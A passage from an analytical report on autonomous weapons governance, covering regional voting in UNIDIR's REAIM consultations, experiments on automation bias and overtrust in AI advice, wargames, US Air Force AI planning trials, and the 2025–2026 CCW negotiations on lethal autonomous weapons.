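| Full control of maintenance | 17 / 15.2 / 14.7 | 5.3 / 8.7 / 4.2 | 3.3 / 3.1 / 3.2 | 8.3 / 16.7 / 0 | 13.6 / 12.1 / 14.7 |
| Access to training and test information | 20.7 / 15.2 / 17.1 | 15.8 / 17.4 / 14.7 | 6.7 / 9.4 / 3.2 | 0 / 12.5 / 14.8 | 18.2 / 18.2 / 13.2 |
| Digital forensics | 3.7 / 6.1 / 7 | 8.4 / 6.5 / 10.5 | 13.3 / 9.4 / 19.4 | 8.3 / 8.3 / 14.8 | 18.2 / 6.1 / 14.7 |
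| Supplier responsible for reliability | 15.6 / 22.7 / 20.9 | 18.9 / 23.9 / 18.9 | 13.3 / 18.8 / 16.1 | 29.2 / 12.5 / 7.4 | 16.7 / 22.7 / 7.4 |
| Supplier discloses new vulnerabilities | 11.1 / 5.3 / 6.2 | 14.7 / 9.8 / 20 | 13.3 / 15.6 / 3.2 | 12.5 / 4.2 / 14.8 | 10.6 / 4.5 / 13.2 |

Neither of the other two measures, full control over decommissioning and a backdoor through which the supplier could monitor faults, got more than 6.5% of the vote in any region.

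### How many people voted

Attendance varied, so Afina did not compare raw votes. Instead, each region's votes for a system add up to 100%, which lets a small meeting be compared with a large one. This is called normalisation:

share = votes for the measure ÷ all votes the region cast for that system

Each person had three votes, so a measure that every participant chose would get a 33.3% share. Multiplying a measure's share by three therefore gives the approximate percentage of people who chose it. The African figure of 20.7% for access to information about the electronic warfare equipment means that about 62% of voters chose it.

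Normalisation also hides the size of the groups, and Afina published the percentages without the totals. Only certain totals produce those percentages, however. In Latin America and the Caribbean, every figure for electronic warfare is a whole number of votes out of 24, with seven votes making 29.2% and five making 20.8%. The smallest totals that fit are:

| Region | Meeting in 2025 | Votes per system | Implied number of voters |
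|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Nairobi, 27–28 August | 129–135 | 43–45 |
| Asia-Pacific | Seoul, 20–21 May | 92–95 | 31–32 |
| West Asia and Middle East | Islamabad, 17–18 June | 66–68 | 22–23 |
| Europe and North America | Geneva and online, 5 June | 30–32 | 10–11 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | New York and online, 8–9 December | 24–27 | 8–9 |

These totals are reconstructed from the percentages, which would be the same if twice as many votes had been split the same way. If the smallest possible totals are right, one vote moves the Latin American and Caribbean figures by about four percentage points and the African figures by less than one. The rise in the Latin American and Caribbean share for legal reviews, from 12.5% for electronic warfare to 25% for the swarm, would then come from three votes.

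The percentages for the European and North American votes on decision support also contain a small error, as they add up to only about 93%. Afina warns that none of the figures represents a regional position.

### Which differences hold up

The most consistent result across the five regions was support for regular legal reviews of decision support systems. These reviews took between 16.1% and 18.5% of the votes in every region, which means that about half of the voters in each chose them. For electronic warfare, the same measure's share ranged from 3% to 23.3%. Some participants said that a decision support system could directly affect civilians and how commanders apply IHL. People in all five regions seem to want more legal scrutiny when a system advises on the use of force.

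Afina also found broad agreement on electronic warfare, with full control of maintenance, access to information and reliability together taking a substantial share of the votes in every region. The percentages only partly support this, because the three measures took 53.3% of the votes in Africa but 23.3% in Europe and North America, less than the 30% expected for three out of ten measures if people voted at random.

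The clearest regional difference is over maintenance. In Africa and in West Asia and the Middle East, between 36% and 51% of voters wanted full control of it, depending on the system. In Europe and North America, about 10% did, probably one person each time. Afina reports that participants in Islamabad linked their preference to the large share of research that government agencies do in their region, and to fears of outside interference, especially near sensitive borders. European and North American states may be more used to long partnerships with contractors. The gap is large and appears for all three systems, but the same people voted on all three, so the three results are not independent.

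Most participants who asked for a complete handover of maintenance also said that they lacked the people or technology to maintain such advanced systems. In Nairobi, maintenance and supplier responsibility for reliability together took 37.9% of the votes on the swarm. Two measures can take more than 33.3% only if some people choose both, so at least one voter in eight must have asked to take over maintenance while still holding the supplier responsible for reliability.

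Independent third-party review looks like another regional difference, but a weaker one. Europe and North America gave it 13.3% for electronic warfare and 16.1% for decision support, while Asia-Pacific gave it 0% and 1.1%. Afina connects the European and North American result with the region's openness to outside reviewers. But that region gave it only 3.1% for the swarm, and Latin America and the Caribbean came closest to it for electronic warfare and decision support. The meetings for these two regions were both held in cities with large UN offices, allowed people to join online, and had few voters. A larger share of diplomats posted to the UN or staff of international organisations could have produced the same pattern. Nobody can check this, because the published figures do not separate officials from other participants.

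The exercise also varied between regions. Participants in Seoul considered sea vehicles for the swarm, while everyone else considered aircraft. This may have mattered little, since the Asia-Pacific figure for reliability, 23.9%, is close to the 22.7% found both in Africa and in West Asia and the Middle East. But the design can't separate the effect of the vehicle from that of the region. The Latin American and Caribbean consultation covered policing and border security as well as military uses. Because participants discussed the measures in groups before voting, a persuasive colleague could also have swayed a whole table, which matters most where there were only one or two tables.

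### When a system works and the result is still bad

The other half of the exercise was about use. Participants reviewed an operation in which an AI system had done what its users told it to, but the result included unintended harm. They then considered what would change if the system had malfunctioned. Participants in Geneva ran out of time for this part, so its lessons come from the other four meetings. Nobody voted on the lessons, and Afina lists them without indicating how many people supported each.

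Separating the two cases was a good choice, because a state that investigates only malfunctions will miss the first kind. If a commander follows sound advice without noticing that the data behind it is a day old, an engineer may find no fault. Participants worried about automation bias under time pressure and wanted a record of whatever influenced the decision. Investigators would also need to know what legal assessment people made, who or what was in the area, and whether the rules of engagement were lawful.

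Participants proposed immediately suspending the system and sending a forensic unit to retrace the decisions, look for the source of any malfunction and check for enemy interference. They also wanted governments to inform the public and neighbouring states quickly, since footage and false stories may spread online before the investigation begins. An accident across a border might call for a joint investigation, and participants asked who should lead it.

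Most of these steps depend on preparation. A forensic unit can't recover a log that the system never kept, and a purchaser can't make a supplier help if the contract doesn't require it. Participants noted that buyers from the Global South could have no effective legal remedy against a foreign company unless the contract settles who is liable after the sale. Yet digital forensics, the measure that would establish technical tools and divide responsibilities in advance, received only 3.7% to 7% of the African votes. People with three votes and a two-month deadline may reasonably have put prevention first, but the discussion of incidents shows that this choice could leave a purchaser without the evidence or supplier help it needs after an incident.

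To prevent a repeat, participants suggested barring the system from zones around sensitive sites and including a way to switch it off. They also paid close attention to what the screen should show. To take an invented example, a decision-support system that gives a strike an "80% success rate" should make clear whether success means destroying the target or destroying it without killing civilians. Participants wanted the same display to show estimates of collateral damage and the presence of civilians, along with the sources of the data behind any risk assessment.

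These lessons carry over to autonomous weapons quite well. The IHL consultations produced similar proposals for records, suspension and renewed review, and some participants pointed out that a measure taken after one attack may also count as one taken before the next. The main difference is that better information on a screen helps a commander decide whether to launch an autonomous munition, but can't help an operator correct it once jamming has cut the link.

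*Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa* (Oyewole, 2025) begins with an accident during a training exercise at the South African military's Lohatla battle school in October 2007. A scenario exercise built on a real case like this would let participants compare their proposed response with what investigators were able to find out.

### Unequal preparation and empty seats

Persi Paoli and colleagues write in the Compendium that many states still have no national position on autonomous weapons, or lack the capacity to take part in multilateral talks about them. A delegation with a written policy and its own military lawyers can test that policy against a scenario, while a delegate without either may be forming a first opinion during the exercise. Their answers should not be treated as equivalent, even though both cast the same number of votes in the REAIM exercise.

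Participants in the REAIM consultations said that visa problems and reliance on English made it harder to take part in the summits. Others complained that parallel invitations to different ministries had caused friction inside governments, or that organisers had neglected the defence sector. Asia-Pacific participants said that the Pacific Islands remained under-represented and that institutions were short of money. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty, published a briefing on Pacific Island states and autonomous weapons in August 2026, which may help those governments prepare.

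Some countries are absent for political reasons. Russia was not invited to the 2024 REAIM summit, hosted by South Korea, or to the one before it, according to The Korea Times (2024). At the 2025 consultations, states raised the absence of certain countries and asked how the hosts chose whom to invite. A REAIM exercise can still show what the invited governments think, but it is much weaker evidence of what might be acceptable to the military powers whose agreement a rule would need.

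The IHL consultations included few engineers or people from affected communities. Most participants were officials, and the rest came mainly from universities. UNIDIR itself concluded that the subject needs technologists, humanitarian workers and grassroots organisations. A group with no engineers can demand that a weapon recognise every local custom without finding out how much data this would take. People from affected communities can describe local habits that an official from the capital may get wrong. A herder, for example, can explain when people in the area carry guns, which route they take in the dry season and whether they would understand a warning.

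Organisers have tried several remedies:

- UNIDIR added a one-day round table for companies, researchers and civil society after four of the REAIM consultations, and opened parts of the Geneva meeting to them.
- Regional partners hosted some of the meetings, and Kenya did so in both 2024 and 2025. RSIS (2025) judged that the 2024 round gave smaller and poorer countries a voice and a chance to reflect on their positions.
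- In January 2026, the chair of the expert group in Geneva held an online consultation for observers, including states outside the CCW, as described in Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*.
- At the REAIM summit in February 2026, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office met companies behind closed doors and launched voluntary guidelines for industry, according to UNIDIR (2026).
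- The Compendium gives states that cannot write their own scenarios a ready-made set.

Online access removes the visa problem, but it has not yet attracted many participants, judging by the few votes from Geneva and New York. The round tables brought in more kinds of expertise, though mostly on a different day from the exercise. Participants also recommended training local trainers and running regular exercises within and across regions. This would probably help unprepared states most, because officials could practise at home before speaking for their government abroad.

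### Other exercises in 2025 and 2026

A simulation at Geneva's Science Diplomacy Week in 2026 addressed unequal expertise by having participants swap roles. Policymakers argued as scientists and scientists as policymakers in a mock session of the expert group, where they had to choose between a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, a moratorium and regulation (GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 3* (2026)). The swap is a simple way to teach each side about the other's constraints, but it doesn't show what either group would choose in its own role.

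Most of the work that regional organisations have publicly reported is in related fields. In West Africa, TechAfrica News' *ECOWAS Integrates Artificial Intelligence to Strengthen Crime Analysis and Regional Security* (2025) describes software for detecting patterns of crime across borders. ECOWAS, the regional bloc, has discussed autonomous weapons at a conference, but participants in a conference do not test their positions against a scenario as they would in an exercise.

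In Southeast Asia, defence institutes from ASEAN, the regional association, discussed AI in defence at a workshop and named disparities among its members as a key challenge, according to RSIS. In a 2025 statement reproduced by Vietnam's National Defence Journal, ASEAN's defence ministers had already recognised the need for safeguards that include human judgement and control over the use of force. A field exercise planned for 2026 with ASEAN's partner countries covers cyber operations, disaster relief and military medicine, Indiplomacy reports.

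Modern Diplomacy's *From Malacca to the Sulu Sea, AI is rewriting maritime security* proposes that ASEAN turn its ministers' statement into detailed rules for encounters at sea and in the air, including a minimum level of human involvement in releasing weapons, and test them in exercises its members already hold. This is a commentator's suggestion, not ASEAN policy. It is appealing because the exercises already have ships, crews and budgets, and because officers would have to follow the rules while doing their jobs instead of discussing them around a table.

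## Wargames and experiments with people at the controls

In UNIDIR's first exercises, experts chose how closely a person should be involved in each step of an attack but did not have to do that person's job. Operator experiments and wargames put people in the position of an operator who must approve or veto a strike, and who may have only a few seconds, poor information and a machine whose recommendations are usually right.

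Military crews have sometimes relied too much on automated systems, which researchers call automation bias, and sometimes rejected good advice from them, which is called algorithm aversion. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them to several failures, including faulty automated identification and a habit of leaving the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

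### What effective control requires

An operator can stop a munition from striking the wrong vehicle only if they notice the error in time, have a working means of stopping the weapon, and use it. An organiser can measure all of this by planting errors in a simulation and recording how many errors operators report, how many seconds remain when they do, how often they then send a stop command, and how many of those commands reach the weapon.

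An operator must complete every step to stop a mistaken strike, so the chances of success at each step multiply. In an invented example, operators notice 80% of errors, are quick enough in 75% of those cases, have a working link in 90% of the cases that remain, and send the command in 90% of those. They stop only 49% of the mistaken strikes (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.9), without doing badly at any one step.

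Planners can estimate the time in advance:

spare time = time from target selection to impact − (video delay + noticing + deciding + command delay + turning away)

In the following example, which also uses invented times, a loitering munition hits its target 15 seconds after selecting it.

| Seconds needed | One munition, fast link | One munition, slow link | Four munitions, fast link |
|---|---|---|---|
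| Video reaches the operator | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Operator notices the error | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Operator decides to stop the attack | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Command reaches the munition | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Munition turns away | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 17 | 19 |
| Spare time | 2 | −2 | −4 |

All three operators are "on the loop", but only the one with a single munition and a fast link can usually stop a strike. Even that operator will sometimes be too slow. If the total time averages 13 seconds with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, about a quarter of attempts will take longer than 15 seconds.

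Making the munition circle for ten more seconds before it dives would leave time to spare in all three cases, but would also give the enemy longer to shoot it down or move the target. No amount of extra time helps if jamming has cut the link.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in 2022, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

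In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm" and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied the source, whether the advice was correct, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 19% for the people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% for those with more familiarity, and fell to 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it, while people who know more also know its limits. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not assign familiarity at random, so other differences between these people could explain the pattern.

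A changed answer is also not necessarily a mistake, because half of the advice was designed to be correct. In practice, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%, so they had little accuracy to lose by taking advice.

Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason why the public and military personnel would differ on such a simple task, so they argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested this by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

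| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the trials compared | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of the trials compared | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. So the public was not a good stand-in for these cadets.

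The evidence is less clear for Kahn and colleagues' suggestion that military training may explain the difference. The cadets volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit, and 55% of those invited did not complete the survey. They also took the test three years after the public did, and chatbots became commonplace in that time.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are less certain. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But they report 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, about the number expected from *all* the easier trials with AI advice (702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560, and 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). If the count includes trials in which the AI agreed, many people counted as rejecting correct advice had been right from the start and had nothing to change. The true rate of algorithm aversion could then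 be much lower than 45%. The finding about wrong advice is more reliable. The cadets probably had more correct first answers for wrong advice to overturn, so removing the extra trials would probably widen the gap.

Kahn and colleagues also credit the cadets with well-calibrated trust, because the cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct, so the result doesn't show that cadets can tell a reliable system from an unreliable one.

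### A robot that guesses

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied a harder decision, first with 135 undergraduates and then with 423 people online.

The participant first learns from a slideshow that the task simulates drone flights over 12 places, some occupied by violent enemies and the rest by friendly civilians. The slides include pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike. Refusing to fire also endangers civilians, because surviving enemies will kill them. The participant then meets a robot, either life-sized or projected on a screen. The robot introduces itself aloud and says that its software processes this kind of image, that it can be wrong, and that the decision belongs to the participant. In the one practice trial, the robot agrees with the participant.

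For the first judgement, the participant sees eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One of the photographs then reappears without its symbol. The participant has unlimited time to recall which symbol it had, and rates their confidence from 0 to 100.

The robot agrees or disagrees with the participant's first choice in a preset order, regardless of whether that choice is correct, and it disagrees half the time. The participant then chooses again, gives a new confidence rating, hears the robot's reaction and decides whether to fire a missile. Firing triggers an animated explosion. Nobody tells the participant whether the target was an enemy.

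**Measurement.** Holbrook and colleagues compared each participant's first judgement with the later ones.

| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed it after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed it after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final judgement correct when the robot had disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Went against the first judgement when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

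People reversed most of the judgements the robot disputed, even though it was only guessing, and became much less accurate. The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Students reacted the same way to the physical robot and the projected one. Online participants gave in 67.9% of the time to a talking humanoid and 65.1% of the time to a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box.

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that their participants were "dramatically disposed to overtrust and defer to unreliable AI". The participants did defer, but given what they knew, this was less foolish than it sounds. Students who changed their answers had started with an average confidence of only 49 out of 100, and their robot partner apparently had software for the job. They also had very little chance of discovering that the robot was useless. A person who is right 72% of the time would disagree with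 an independent machine that is right 90% of the time in about four trials out of 12. This robot disagreed in six, and without feedback, few people would notice two extra disagreements.

Holbrook's participants gave in far more often than those in the aircraft task. One likely reason is that they had only a memory of a brief flash, whereas the aircraft stayed on the screen and participants could check its features against a guide. This is a hypothesis, since the studies differ in many other ways. It matters for weapons because the operator of a munition in fog, with only the weapon's own camera to go by, is in a position closer to that of Holbrook's participants.

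Neither experiment used serving operators, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military targeting. Participants in both also had to make a decision every time, much like an operator in the loop who approves strikes. An operator on the loop gets no such prompt and has to notice a problem unaided while the weapon keeps operating. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure failures to act when a system gives no alert, so these results are more informative about approval than about a veto.

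### When the enemy can respond

In an experiment, the researcher plans the machine's errors, whereas players in a wargame face opponents who look for weaknesses. An early example is the wargame behind *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND. It was set in a future where China dominated its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and all sides had autonomous systems.

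The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Yuna Wong, the lead author, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers had wondered whether robots might just destroy one another without anyone caring. But the fighting grew until it killed people, and Wong said "it was a different game" after the first deaths.

Players also changed how autonomous their weapons were to signal resolve. Experts who score a single attack treat the level of human control as a safety measure, but players in the game used it to make threats. Giving weapons more autonomy showed that a side might not be able to hold them back. A government could therefore loosen human control in a crisis even if its officers thought this made each attack riskier.

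A game designer ran nearly identical games, described in War on the Rocks, in which someone had shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Players tended to escalate less when the aircraft was a drone. Despite first appearances, this fits Wong's account quite well, since in both cases the loss of machines provoked players less than the loss of people. RAND's players also had to deal with weapons that acted faster than they could manage.

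In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) studied a much smaller fight between American and Russian companies of ground troops. They adapted a commercial board game, adding robotic combat vehicles and rules for countermeasures such as jamming. Participants played one game without the new technology and one with it.

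Opponents could exploit the weaknesses of the remotely operated vehicles more easily than those of crewed or fully autonomous vehicles. Players often used the robotic vehicles as bait. The result depends on how the designers wrote the rules, but it is consistent with the pressure towards autonomy that jamming has since created in Ukraine.

### Trials of military teams

The US Air Force has been testing AI planning tools with its officers in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The tools propose courses of action, such as which aircraft should strike which target and by what route.

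In the second trial, in 2025, a headquarters using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. The AI tools were about 400 times as fast per plan. Not all of their plans were viable, although the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people.

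The third trial took place in Las Vegas in September 2025. Six industry teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the tools produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes, and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the people's plans.

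These large differences are evidence that AI can already beat trained staff at this kind of planning. The exact margin is less certain, because Henley, who writes for the Air Force, compares the best machine with typical human performance and does not give the number of people or plans. Breaking Defense (2026) reports only that "at least one" of the algorithms made fewer errors than the humans.

Henley does not report how many bad plans the operators caught, a number that matters more for human control. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and said this had increased her trust. An officer who knows that a plan is imperfect may use it well, but growing trust is a good sign only if the officer can still find what needs correcting.

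The speed at which software generates solutions makes them harder for people to check. In the second trial, two suppliers each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One person spending ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to check one supplier's output. Even if 97% were viable, the list would still contain about 180 bad solutions. Software would have to filter the list, and the human decision would depend on what the filter had left out.

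The Air Force held a larger two-week experiment in May 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that initial trends again showed much faster decisions, though the analysis was still under way in July. None of these trials tested whether a person could stop a weapon after launch.

### How much one game can show

The main weakness of wargames as evidence is that people play them so few times. Reviewers writing in War on the Rocks found that most games described as "analytic" lacked adequate statistics or control groups, and that games were normally run only a few times, with uncontrolled variables. They accept that money is a constraint.

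If a game on autonomous weapons is played once and escalates, that is weak evidence that most such games would, because the result would have a 20% chance of occurring even if four in five games ended without escalation. Repeating a game reduces this uncertainty only slowly. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a scenario about an AI emergency four times in *Infinite Potential*, which is more than most designers manage. Yet if operators kept control in all four games, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53% (at the usual 95% confidence level).

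An organiser comparing two conditions would need about 23 games in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in escalation from 20% to 60% of games. With six players per game, that means 276 people.

Ten decisions by one team should not be counted as results from ten independent teams. Lecture slides from ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament and conflict, list several possible units of analysis, including the game, the player within a game and the player within a round. Whichever unit the analyst uses, the statistics have to allow for decisions that come from the same people.

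The choice of players also affects the findings. The cadets' results show that a student sample can exaggerate how easily wrong advice misleads military personnel. But cadets are also students, and experienced air-defence operators might do better, or might have learned from years of false alarms to ignore warnings. Finding out would require testing such operators.

A scenario's design can also influence how players act. RAND designed its game to examine whether decisions at machine speed could produce escalation at machine speed, and players who recognise that purpose may escalate more readily. Holbrook and colleagues ruled out the peaceful option by telling participants that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths. Both design choices had good reasons, but they limit how far the results apply to real operators, who can often wait or ask for another look.

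The drone game in War on the Rocks has a better design. Its two versions differed in only one fact, and players were randomly assigned to them, so it is unlikely that all the cautious people played the same version. Tarraf and colleagues also had a baseline game, but their participants played both versions, so what they learned in one could have affected how they played the other.

A similar design would suit exercises on autonomous weapons. An organiser could randomly assign teams a munition that allows either 15 or 25 seconds for a veto, plant the same errors in both groups' exercises, and count how many strikes each group stops.

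### Language models as players

Language models could make wargames easier to repeat. A model can play a crisis a thousand times overnight, more runs than any organiser could staff with generals. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that a senior US Air Force official said on 30 November 2026 that AI would transform military wargames in the coming years.

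Those thousand runs are useful as evidence about people only if the model decides as people do. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) tests this by comparing the responses of 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with responses simulated by language models. Every new model needs its own comparison. The models of early 2024 are several generations old, so a match or mismatch found then would not carry over to current ones.

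Running more simulated games does not make a model behave more like human teams. If human teams would open fire in 30% of games and a model does so in 45%, 10,000 simulated games will estimate the model's 45% very precisely. The model could also match people on average in one scenario but differ from them once the organiser adds civilians or cuts a communications link, which are the changes that matter here.

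Simulated players are an even weaker substitute in operator experiments. A person may miss an error because the picture was on screen for only half a second, or because three other munitions needed attention. A model that reads a written description of the scene has neither difficulty, so its score does not predict how a tired operator would perform. Models are more useful before the people arrive, when organisers can run them through hundreds of versions of a scenario to find where the rules break down or one option always wins.

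### Preparing operators

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to control a system meaningfully. They seek remedies in training, design and organisational processes. The experiments give some idea of what these remedies would involve.

Training should include planted errors in the system's advice. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues (2026) found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more reliable weapon could therefore have a less alert supervisor when it fails. Trainees should also be given correct advice that looks wrong, or they may learn to reject all advice and repeat the error of the Vincennes. Instructors should record cases of both accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice.

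A short demonstration of AI may lead people to rely on it too much. Horowitz and Kahn found the most reliance on AI among people with moderate familiarity, and an afternoon's introduction might produce that level of familiarity. According to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), making Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Making them comfortable is the wrong goal if their comfort grows faster than their ability to spot mistakes.

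Holbrook and colleagues suggest interfaces that make people think before they see the machine's advice, or that show the advice only on request. Such measures have reduced overtrust in a study of meal planning. But Holbrook's participants had unlimited time to give their own answer first, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Asking for a first opinion is not enough if the operator has nothing to check it against. A second sensor, or the original image beside the machine's label, would probably help more.

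The time budget can be used to set workload limits. If the spare time is negative, a commander could assign fewer munitions to each person or have the munitions wait longer before diving. The budget should use measured times instead of the invented ones, and the limit should allow for slow responses as well as average ones.

Breaking Defense (2024), describing a tabletop exercise about a future crisis in the South China Sea, noted that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive even when the link works. Operators who are used to a poor picture may not realise at once that it has frozen. An exercise can test this by cutting the link without warning and timing how long the operator takes to notice. It can also check whether the munition then does what the operator predicted before launch.

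## How results reach governments and draft rules

An exercise can affect the rules when an official who took part writes a finding into a national position. A defence ministry may also respond by changing its doctrine (its official guidance on how forces fight) or the questions its lawyers ask when they review a new weapon. A delegation may cite the finding in a working paper (a written submission to the talks) or turn it into proposed wording. Ministries rarely publish their internal papers, so the Geneva drafts are the best place to look for an exercise's influence.

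### The drafts of 2025 and 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems spent 30 days of formal meetings on its draft elements, ten a year from 2024 to 2026, according to its chair in a United Nations transcript. The five parts of its 18 December 2025 text covered a description of the weapons, confirmation that international humanitarian law applies to them, prohibitions and measures of human control, testing and legal review, and accountability. All of it was provisional, because delegations had agreed that no part was settled until the whole text was.

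The prohibitions mostly restated existing law. For example, states must not use weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, or weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The measures on human control were more detailed but weaker, because they were worded only as steps states "should" take.

The chair issued a new version on 5 June 2026 and a draft report on 7 July. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft a strong and sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. It urged states to keep several parts, including a requirement that the functions that identify, select and engage targets be "adequately predictable and reliable". The ICRC also wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships.

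The last day of the September session went badly for this plan. Le Poidevin reported that morning that the US and Russia might prevent any agreement (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). The two countries then spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI. Each country had about ten legal experts in its delegation, and the changes came so fast that smaller delegations could not keep up (凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, 2026).

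The Post relied on three people familiar with the meeting and on documents its reporters had seen. The US State Department and the Russian Foreign Ministry did not answer its questions, so their reasons for each deletion are unknown.

Nearly 130 countries accepted the result, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was still enough to begin negotiations.

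### What governments want

The clearest public account of the reasons comes from an online consultation in May 2025, which Varella (2025) summarised for a civil society group in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*. The chair asked whether people must always directly control or oversee a weapon while it selects and engages a target, or can exercise control earlier.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The American delegation said IHL contains no such requirement and that states understand the phrase in different ways. It wanted the group to spell out existing legal duties and specific measures for meeting them. Russia found the phrase subjective. It accepted that limits on targets, time and area can be forms of control, but insisted that each state should choose its own forms of control.

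Britain and Australia agreed with the Americans that human control is not a separate legal requirement, yet both supported the phrase. Britain did so on practical grounds, arguing that people cannot ensure a weapon complies with the law unless they can make informed judgements about its use and control its effects. Brazil liked the phrase because the control a weapon needs depends on the weapon, its surroundings and its mission. Austria and Belgium would have preferred the stronger word "meaningful". Austria answered the objection that this would be new law by saying that states are there to make new law, as they did for cluster munitions.

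South Korea wanted new rules but thought the phrase was too vague to stand alone, so it asked for a footnote or a single page explaining it. Austria suggested an annex with examples of best practice.

Australia, Brazil, France and Germany answered the chair's question about timing by saying that direct control is not always necessary. Germany expected people to exercise most control before the weapon selects a target. France emphasised programming and mission limits, with more direct control in some situations. Human Rights Watch replied that a person has to judge proportionality at the time of the attack, and that the usefulness of a kill switch depends on how long an operator has to press it. Operator experiments can measure that time, but nobody in Varella's account of this discussion cited one.

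At the May 2025 meeting the American delegation asked for specific measures in place of a general phrase, but at the September 2026 meeting it reportedly helped to delete several specific measures. This weakens the hope that practical exercises can get around the legal dispute. Experts at SIPRI's and UNIDIR's exercises found practical measures easier to agree on than law, but they gave up nothing by agreeing, whereas a government that accepts a measure may have to redesign a weapon or explain later why it didn't.

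### The November conference

The CCW's parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. The most detailed account is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), in the newsletter of Lex International. Løvold clearly wanted a treaty, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the same outcome.

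Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The final wording emerged in stages:

- By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text.
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", though few people seemed to know what that was.
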